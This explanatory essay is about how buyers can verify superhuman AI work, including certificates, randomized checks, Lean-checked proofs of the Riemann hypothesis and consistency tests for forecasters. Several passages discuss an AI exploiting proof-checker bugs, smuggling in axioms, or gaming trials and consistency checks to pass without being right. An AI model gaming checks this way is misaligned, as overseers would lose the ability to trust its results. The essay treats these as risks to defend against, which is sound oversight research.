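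The NIST elliptic curve seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Jerry Solinas of the NSA had misremembered making them from a joke sentence, perhaps one asking for a raise for himself and a colleague. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own program to test the clock explanation before paying the prize he had announced three years earlier. For the curve P-256, the program starts the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and cuts the output into 160-bit pieces. The 1,842nd piece is the published seed.

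A coincidental match is extremely unlikely. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Trying each second as a starting time, and looking at the first 10,000 pieces each time, would give about 630 billion candidates. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance that an unrelated seed would appear among those candidates is less than one in 10³⁶.

The date and the position prove where the seed came from, but people wanted to know whether the curves were safe. Valsorda's program finds 21 usable seeds up to the last published one from each starting time, and the standards contain only ten of them. He has found no good explanation for the missing ones, so in principle the NSA could have picked its favourites. But he argues that even if the NSA could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 candidates, it had only about a billion (2³⁰) options, and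 the most worrying attack proposed needed a choice among 2⁷⁰. That argument rules out the attack, but following it takes some knowledge of cryptography, whereas anyone who can run a program can confirm the seeds.

### Certificates and the class NP

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, observes that people tend to expect checking a result to take about as much effort as producing it, because they imagine retracing the steps. A certificate, such as the factors of RSA-896 or the date and position for P-256, lets a buyer check the result without retracing them.

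In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the certificate is hard. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For example, "Can a van visit these 20 towns and return home in under 900 km?" is in NP because the route is the certificate, and the buyer can check it by adding up the distances and ticking off the towns.

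P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without any help. Most computer scientists believe, but nobody has proved, that NP contains questions that are not in P, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find. In November 2026 Claude proved a related statement about algebra, but Eisele notes that whether P equals NP remains open. A buyer can use a certificate without waiting for a proof either way. If P equals NP, the van's owner could in principle find the route without a supplier, but checking a delivered route would work as before.

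The definition guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes", so a buyer who can easily check a solution may have no easy way to check a claim that no better one exists. Suppose the supplier reports that no route under 900 km exists. Twenty towns allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need almost two years to try them all. Better methods can settle 20 towns in moments, but nobody knows how to write a short, quickly checkable proof of such a claim for every possible map, and most experts doubt that it can be done.

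Factoring is unusual because a buyer can confirm that the answer is complete. A number has only one set of prime factors, so once the buyer knows that the two factors of RSA-896 are prime, it knows there are no others. In other cases, a supplier may be able to write a formal proof that a computer can check line by line, though the proof may be enormous.

A buyer can avoid much of this difficulty by wording the order differently. If it asks for a route under 900 km instead of the shortest route, it only has to check the route it gets, rather than a claim about every other route. To find out how much shorter a route could be, it can ask the supplier for a proved lower limit on the length, like the one for the shipping containers.

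### Random questions about a large table

A buyer can check some results without redoing the work, even when they have no certificate shorter than the result itself. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this for matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third and takes up much of the computing time in science and AI.

Suppose workshop A orders one pump and two motors, and workshop B orders three pumps and four motors. A pump contains 2 kg of steel and no copper, while a motor contains 1 kg of steel and 5 kg of copper. The supplier has to work out how much of each metal each workshop's order needs, and delivers this:

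| | Steel | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop A | 4 kg | 10 kg |
| Workshop B | 10 kg | 21 kg |

The last number should be 20. To check the table without recalculating it, the buyer tosses a coin for each metal and looks only at the combined weight of the metals that come up heads. It works out that weight for one pump and one motor, multiplies by the numbers ordered, and compares the total with the supplier's table. Workshop A's row always agrees. For workshop B there are four equally likely cases:

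| Metals chosen | Weight of a pump and a motor | Buyer's total for B | Supplier's total for B | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Steel | 2 and 1 | 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 | 10 | No |
| Copper | 0 and 5 | 3 × 0 + 4 × 5 = 20 | 21 | Yes |
| Both | 2 and 6 | 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 30 | 31 | Yes |

One round finds the error half the time, and it exposes any wrong table, whatever its size, at least half the time. If the buyer tosses the coins for every column except the one containing a wrong entry, the last coin decides whether that entry counts towards its row's total. Because the entry is wrong, the row's total cannot match the buyer's both with the entry and without it, so at least one side of the coin exposes the error.

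A wrong table passes one round of checking with probability at most ½, and all 20 rounds with probability at most (½)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A correct table always passes. If the tables have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, multiplying them the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. Twenty rounds of checking take about six billion steps, less than 1% of the work.

This check's one-in-a-million bound holds even if the supplier has made its error as hard to find as possible, because all the randomness comes from the buyer's own coin tosses. The check therefore doesn't depend on representative tasks or independent failures, as a run of successful trials does. But the buyer has to toss the coins after delivery, because a supplier who knew that the buyer would look only at steel could write anything in the copper column.

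### Questioning a stronger party

Questioning the supplier sometimes lets a buyer check even a claim that nothing of a certain kind exists. Computer scientists developed a way to do this in the 1980s, called an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier asks a powerful but untrusted prover a series of random questions.

Suppose a supplier claims that two rail maps with the station names removed show different networks, meaning that no way of matching up the stations would make them the same. A matching would prove that the networks are the same, but nobody knows a short proof that always works for showing that they differ. The buyer can test the claim by secretly tossing a coin to choose one map, redrawing it with the stations shuffled, and asking the supplier which map it came from. If the networks differ, a capable supplier can always tell. If they are the same, the supplier can only guess,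 because the redrawn map could have come from either. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers are strong evidence that the networks differ.

Around 1990, computer scientists proved that interactive proofs can check a wide range of claims, including that no van route under 900 km exists. To turn this claim into a sum, the buyer writes a formula that equals 1 for every route under 900 km and 0 for every other candidate. If the formula's values over all candidates add up to 0, no such route exists. If describing a candidate takes 50 yes-or-no choices, the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms, too many for the buyer to add up.

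Two choices are enough to show how the buyer avoids adding them. Take the formula f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the sum is 9. To prove this, the supplier first adds up over y only and sends the result, which still contains x:

g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 7x + 1

The buyer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 8 = 9. A supplier who had lied about the total would have to send a different line, and two different straight lines cross at most once. So the buyer picks a random number from a large range, say x = 5, and asks the supplier to justify g(5) = 36. The supplier sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 10 + 16y, and the buyer checks that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 26 = 36. The buyer then picks y = 3, gets h(3) = 58, and calculates f(5, 3) = 10 + 3 + 45 = 58 itself.

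A false claim at the start can pass the check only if one of the buyer's random numbers falls where a false line crosses the true one. With 50 choices, the buyer asks 50 questions and evaluates the formula once. In real problems, the lines are replaced by curves, which can cross at a few more points, so the buyer picks its numbers from a larger range.

The method is easy for the buyer but often impractical, because the supplier still has to do the enormous sum. The buyer must also be able to write the claim as an exact formula, f, and calculate it, but nobody can write a formula that equals 1 when a city plan is wise. If the formula omits a bridge closure, the supplier can correctly prove a claim that doesn't match the real roads. Proposals for AI systems to debate in front of a human judge apply a similar idea to claims that nobody can put into a formula, but without the one-in-a-million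 guarantee.

### When the supplier keeps the certificate

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods, because attackers could use them.

Cryptographers have ways to prove such a claim without giving away the method. If the weaknesses let someone work out private keys, a stranger could publish a new public key and ask for the matching private key, and anyone could check the answer. Zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of interactive proof, reveal nothing except that the claim is true. The buyer of the rail-map proof, for instance, learns that the networks differ but not how the supplier can tell. But either approach would require the companies to reveal which algorithm they had broken, and they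 were keeping that secret too. If the weaknesses only make an attack easier, but still impractical, there might not be any broken key to show.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but declined to name the algorithms involved. The public therefore has to rely on the agency's word. That word is good evidence, since the agency employs experts and has little to gain from a false alarm. But the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so the two governments' statements may rest on a single check. A buyer who agrees to let a third party inspect secret evidence should find out whether that party repeated the work or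 only read about it.

### Is checking easier than doing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Jan Leike, who then led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, argued that evaluation is generally easier than generation. He pointed to the complexity class NP, to spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and to shoppers who can compare phones they could never build. He proposed that AI systems do safety research while people concentrate on judging it.

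John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, objected that NP is a misleading example. It contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that solutions in general are easy to check. As a counterexample, he noted that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. For instance, a short program can search for an exception to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one, so predicting whether it will stop means settling the conjecture. Checking is harder than writing here because a checker must handle any program it is given, while a programmer can stick to programs they understand.

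Leike had himself conceded that shoppers are bad at judging food supplements, because they would need a laboratory to test them. He also expected work designed to mislead to be much harder to evaluate. If code is too dangerous to run before review, he thought that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

Leike's best evidence about difficult work comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of its papers, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the reviewers closed a little over a third of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. That is still a real signal for about 1% of the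 effort, but agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Both committees will probably miss a flaw that takes 100 hours to find.

The cryptographic weaknesses support Wentworth's objection. Anthropic and OpenAI write that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Cryptographers trust a system when it has survived many attempts to break it, and these systems were in wide use. Judging them secure had taken far more work than designing them, and the judgement was wrong. Checking that a system has no weakness is like checking that no shorter route exists, because the checker has to search for a counterexample.

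Once someone had found the weaknesses, though, governments could confirm them within months. Leike had made this narrower point in a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If an AI assistant points to a line of code and an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug much more easily than they could find it. Such a bug report is a witness of error, a specific demonstration that a result is wrong. It works like a certificate, but it justifies rejecting the work instead of accepting it.

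People often call a job "easy to check" when only the visible part of it is. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but only moments for other people to see working. Users can see that the site shows their photographs, but they can't see whether it keeps their passwords safe.

The halting example leaves out the buyer's option to refuse work it can't check. The buyer could require every loop in a program to have a fixed maximum number of repetitions, which guarantees that the program will stop. This limits the supplier's freedom, but the buyer no longer has to solve an impossible problem. The same approach works for any property the supplier can build in visibly, though it may rule out the best solutions.

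Where that is not possible, "contains no serious flaw" is a poor acceptance criterion, because nobody can tell when it has been met. A buyer can verify that "two named teams searched for 500 hours each and found no serious flaw", though how much this proves depends on how good the searchers are. The internet's cryptography had passed a far longer search by human experts, so a contract should also say who will search again, and who will pay for it, when a more capable AI system becomes available.

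## What had to be checked to accept the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code. He published no readable version, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Mathematicians certified the proof as correct the next day, although nobody had read it through.

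Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 while studying how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He used the zeta function, ζ. For any complex number s whose real part is above 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function from there to every other complex number except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, ζ equals zero only at points whose real part is ½. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a simple estimate.

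People had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so anyone accepting the machine's proof had no earlier proof to compare it with. A buyer of superhuman work is in much the same position, though a human team might eventually have proved the hypothesis.

### What a proof assistant does

Alpöge's code is written in Lean, a proof assistant that combines a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs with software that checks them. In Lean, a proof of "if n is even, then n² is even" works like a function that takes a proof that a number is even and returns a proof that the number's square is even. Applying it to 6 requires a proof that 6 is even, and Lean checks that the proof supplied proves exactly that. Longer proofs are built from such steps, which ultimately reduce to the basic rules of logic.

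Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean counts a proof as valid only once a small program called the kernel has checked it. The AI system that wrote the proof and the tools that fill in routine steps can be unreliable, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. Useless lines slow the check but can't get a false theorem through. A computer can therefore check the 17 million lines without anyone reading them.

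The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions for any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first is whether the Lean statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intend. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used these questions as its four acceptance criteria. Buzzard had published them before the proof was released, so nobody could accuse the judges of choosing criteria to suit it.

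### The line that people had to read

The formal statement is one line of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In ordinary notation:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third is there because mathematicians leave ζ undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ(1) an arbitrary one.

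This line states the Riemann hypothesis only if ζ is defined correctly. Suppose ζ were defined as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where the sum converges, and as 1 everywhere else. That function has no zeros, so the formal statement would be true and easy to prove, but it would have nothing to do with the primes.

There was good evidence that the real definition was right. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before anyone had a proof. In the same project, they formalised a known result about primes, where a bad definition would likely have caused trouble. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. In procurement terms, people independent of the supplier had written and reviewed the specification before delivery.

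That was less true of the rest of the release. Alpöge's code proves five theorems, including the corresponding hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that three statements about these functions came with the release, so somebody still had to read them. In two of them, changing a "less than" to "less than or equal to" would include genuine zeros off the line and make the statement false. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to his explanation of why all five theorems mean what they should.

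### Proving an easier problem

A formal statement can be wrong by being too strong or too weak. Buzzard gives an example of one that is too strong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. His two lines of Lean look like that theorem but use natural numbers, which include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. Someone who asked for a proof would get nothing and would have to work out why.

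A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof does compile. In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, a formal version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The problem starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether every large enough number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. Aristotle proved that it is, and Lean accepted the proof.

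However, the formal version let every base contribute a 1, because d⁰ = 1. In 1996, Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder question, in which the powers start above d⁰. With the 1s, the proof takes only a few lines. If each power N is at most one more than the sum of all the smaller powers, across all the bases, the sums leave no gaps. For a base d, the powers below N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, these sums total at least N − 1, which is just enough. Without the 1s, each base contributes 1 less and the argument fails.

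Lean had checked the proof correctly, and the mistake in the statement was partly Erdős's. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that two of the three papers in which Erdős posed the problem leave out a condition, and without it the answer follows from a known result. Someone who copied the problem exactly from either of those papers would still have asked for a proof of the wrong statement. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

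Sometimes the formal theorem isn't meant to be the one in the title. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code in these cases proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

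The amount that people have to read varies widely. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes one line on top of Mathlib, while Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement needs about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group, since the statement would then be false, but it is weaker evidence that the definitions aren't so loose that the list includes too much, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

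### What the computers checked

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran most of the machine checks on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the results as they stood at 22:05 UTC that evening:

| What might have been wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not compile | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors; finished at 16:43 |
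| Somebody has altered Mathlib | Compare its files with the official copies | Identical |
| The proof uses an extra assumption | List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| A step does not follow | Run every file through the kernel again | All accepted by about 18:17 |
| The kernel has a bug | Run nanoda, a separately written checker | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes |
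| The theorems differ from the intended statements | Compare them with a file that imports only Mathlib | All five match; finished at 21:19 |

The third check matters because anyone can add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest supplier could add the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, and the code would still compile. The last check matters because a theorem named after the Riemann hypothesis could state something else. To rule this out, the community wrote a short file that gave the statement without a proof, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement.

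A kernel bug was a real possibility. Breitner recounts that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and a short spike of discoveries followed, including some in Lean's kernel. People worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this without being asked, but Lean's developers responded to the worry by encouraging more independent checkers, and there are now 36.

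Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. It accepted the Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The proof had to pass several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, whereas the makers of the Hubble mirror had relied on one instrument and dismissed the others.

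Some of the checkers gave no verdict at first. The versions of con-leche and a similar checker that came with Lean could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, though a newer con-leche could. A third checker reached its step limit on five files, then accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Neither event was a rejection, but a buyer in a commercial dispute might call it one. A contract should therefore distinguish "rejected" from "no verdict" and state which changes to the checking tools are allowed after delivery. Raising a time limit is harmless, but making a checker accept a new kind of step needs its own review.

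Checking also required large computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier project, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On his own computer, he had kept the code in a sandbox, isolated from everything else, because compiling unknown code can in theory delete files. For the Riemann proof, the communities ran the checkers on an exported copy that contained no runnable code.

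By the afternoon of 21 November, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, finished his checks that day and found no errors. He and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, so the supplier's AI helped to operate the tests. Separate programs determined whether the proof passed; it would be worrying if Claude had done that. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that anyone could repeat his checks.

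On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The statements of the five theorems were unchanged, so nobody had to study them again. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted it in a five-hour run. When acceptance criteria depend only on the result, a buyer can use the same tests on a completely rebuilt product.

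### The referees and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians had already faced a proof too large to referee. In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of this that combined some 300 pages of text with extensive computer calculations.

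The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned twelve referees. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer work. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005. By then, Hales had started work on a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and is about 500,000 lines long. By comparison, Anthropic's AI generated its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

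The referees were 99% certain, but nobody could say which part of the proof the remaining doubt concerned or what further work would remove it. The formal proof replaced that doubt with narrower questions about the statement and the checkers. Conventional proofs still depend on readers, though AI now helps them find errors. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

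Hales's referees could follow the plan of his proof but couldn't confirm the details, whereas computers had confirmed every detail of Alpöge's proof before mathematicians had worked out its plan.

### Should somebody have to understand it?

Rubinstein immediately began writing a readable account with the help of three AI systems, and two days after the release his draft was 265 pages long. It derived the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduced to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them. The formal proof had already settled these steps, but the readable argument was still incomplete.

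People already disagreed about whether that should count against acceptance. In a lecture in October 2026, Tao asked how comfortable people would be with a cancer treatment produced by AI. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes the thought experiment this way: the treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval, but no human understands how the AI found it. A Chinese news report, *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至* (文婷, 2026), adds the question of whether patients would want at least one cancer specialist to understand how the treatment works before they are injected with it.

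Critics replied that someone with stage 4 cancer would of course take it. They argued that a correct result is enough, and that demanding that people understand it is nostalgia or gatekeeping. Medicine gives them some support. Bayer was selling aspirin by 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it works until 1971. His explanation didn't guarantee safety either, since studies of patients didn't link aspirin to a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from viral infections until about 1980.

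Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks that defenders of understanding lose this argument when they treat understanding as a pleasant state of mind to have once the cure exists. For her, understanding matters because something can go wrong. The AI in Tao's example might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. Somebody then has to be answerable for the claim, able to explain what it rests on and respond to challenges. Otherwise, there is no one to consult when the treatment fails.

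The two sides disagree less about the Riemann hypothesis than about medicine, because in mathematics people can judge correctness separately from everything else. A buyer who wants to know only whether the hypothesis is true gains almost nothing by requiring someone to understand the proof. A treatment, unlike a proved theorem, can fail in cases nobody tested, such as older patients, because a trial covers only the kinds of patients who enrolled, for as long as doctors followed them. A formal certificate for the treatment would cover only a mathematical model of the body, and somebody would have to judge whether the model is accurate. Understanding how the treatment works is one way to guess where it will fail outside the trial.

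The mathematician Henry Cohn objects in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that, even in pure mathematics, people can't simply order answers from mathematicians and leave the reasons aside, because without crucial understanding they can't work out what they need to know. This is a problem of validation. Erdős's problem is a small example, since someone who had understood why the 1s made it easy would have asked a different question. Tao argues in *Math 2.0* (2026), the slides for his lecture, that solving problems was a good proxy for the field's deeper goals while proofs were scarce, but that now that AI has made them abundant, pursuing solutions alone harms mathematics as a whole.

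A buyer who needs people to understand the proof should order that separately, because checking that a proof is correct doesn't explain it. "Experts must understand the proof" is too vague to serve as a criterion. Rubinstein's draft suggests a better one, that a written account must prove each of its numbered hypotheses or cite a published proof. The buyer could also require specialists who have studied the account to use its method on a related problem without the AI's help. The explanation should have its own deadline and payment, so that accepting a correct result doesn't have to wait for it. People may be unable to follow any explanation of some superhuman work, so a buyer who makes an explanation a condition of acceptance must be willing to reject a correct result.

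## Can accuracy be measured without an answer key?

Most work comes without a proof that a computer can check. A buyer who orders 10,000 diagnoses or forecasts from an AI system gets only the answers and wants to know how many are right. The usual method is to compare a sample with trusted answers, but none exist for a superhuman task.

Software engineers call the lack of an answer key the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever tells a tester what the correct output is. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people write some programs because nobody knows the answer. Engineers, for example, use a program to calculate how far a new bridge will sway in the wind because they don't already know.

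### Relations between answers

Metamorphic testing does not need an oracle. The tester runs a program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related in the way the correct answers would be.

Suppose a program is meant to find the shortest round trip for a delivery van, and it reports 870 km for 20 towns. The tester can't tell whether that is right, but knows how the right answer would change if the question changed. Renumbering the towns must leave it the same, and doubling every distance must double it. Adding a 21st town can't make the trip shorter, as long as driving directly between two towns is never longer than going through a third.

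The tester adds a town, and the program now reports a shorter trip of 855 km. At least one of the two answers must be wrong. If the program gives its route, the tester can find out which by adding up the distances. If they total 855 km, the van could drive the same route without stopping at the extra town, so the shortest 20-town trip is at most 855 km and the first answer was wrong. The shorter route is a witness of error, which the tester found without knowing the shortest trip.

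However, a program that made every distance 10% too long would pass all three checks. Consistency checks can prove that at least one answer is wrong, but not that any are right.

### Chess positions and forecasts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. People can see that it wins, but they can't judge its evaluation of a single position, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They know some rules the evaluations should follow, though. For example, if a position has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who will win, so it shouldn't change the evaluation.

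| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Evaluation moved by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move the program recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but a beginner could recognise them. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

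The number of errors found also depended on how the testers searched. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large errors when, instead of testing random positions, they used a search that bred positions to maximize inconsistency. An acceptance criterion such as "no inconsistencies above 0.5" therefore needs to state how the testers will search and for how long.

Consistency checks also suit forecasts, because the buyer may have to act years before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money a gambler could make from it. Suppose an AI system gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first party wins, and another 60 cents for a ticket on the second. The gambler sells it both tickets,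 collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The paper's actual measure is a little more complicated, and penalises gaps more heavily when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Paleka and colleagues then compared ten such checks with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). One check requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule correlated strongly with poor forecasting, at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions that check was useless or misleading.

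Some checks are easier than others to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule about opposites but fails the rule about A and B, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the study covered only a few models, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A system built to pass the checks might therefore not forecast any better.

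Attempts to build such systems support that worry. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove some kinds of inconsistency, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that a newer forecaster, GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, still contradicted itself. One remedy they tried was asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts. This removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse.

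Their own method did better by training a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the answers. This cut the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but without the reasoning the improvement in the score was only 2.7%. A contradiction seems most useful as a sign that somebody should recheck the reasoning.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers show excellent consistency on two simple measures. Those measures compare the outcomes listed under a single event, whereas Yuan and colleagues asked the forecaster each question separately, which may explain why the results differ. A buyer should ask related questions in separate sessions, because a system that sees them together can make its answers match without making them better.

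### A ceiling for people and a floor for the model

When people can't write a reliable answer key, how often their own answers agree is still some evidence of how accurate they are. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) use this agreement to compare a model with people at sorting items into categories. They assume that each item has a true category, which nobody sees.

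They begin with a ceiling on human accuracy. Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Suppose one is right with probability a and the other with probability b. If one person being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, both are right with probability at least ab, and so

agreement ≥ a × b

If a panel's members have an average accuracy of h, their average pairwise agreement is at least h² when the average includes each member's perfect agreement with themselves. Their average accuracy is therefore at most the square root of that agreement.

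The model agrees with the panel's majority answer when both are right or when both make the same mistake. Its rate of agreement with the panel is therefore a lower bound on its accuracy if, on the items the panel gets wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the panel's mistake.

Suppose five experts label the same items, and each pair agrees on 81% of them. There are 25 ways to pick a first and a second expert, including five that pick the same expert twice:

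(5 × 1 + 20 × 0.81) / 25 = 0.848, and √0.848 ≈ 0.921

The experts' average accuracy is therefore at most 92.1%. If the model matches the majority answer on 94% of the items, it is right at least 94% of the time and beats the average expert by at least 1.9 percentage points. These figures come from a sample, so the buyer has to allow for sampling error. Under Xu and colleagues' formulas, the buyer would need about 12,000 items to be 95% confident that the model is better than the average expert by any margin.

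They applied the method to 10,000 sentence pairs, for which five people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. By this method, the average person's accuracy was at most 90.4%. A 2020 model called SemBERT matched the panel on 91.9% of the pairs.

The items must be independent of one another, though the experts need not be. If the items are correlated, the effective sample is smaller than the number of items. The method's weak point is its assumption that the model doesn't favour the panel's mistakes. A program that copied the panel would always agree with it, so the method would rate the program as perfect even when the panel was wrong.

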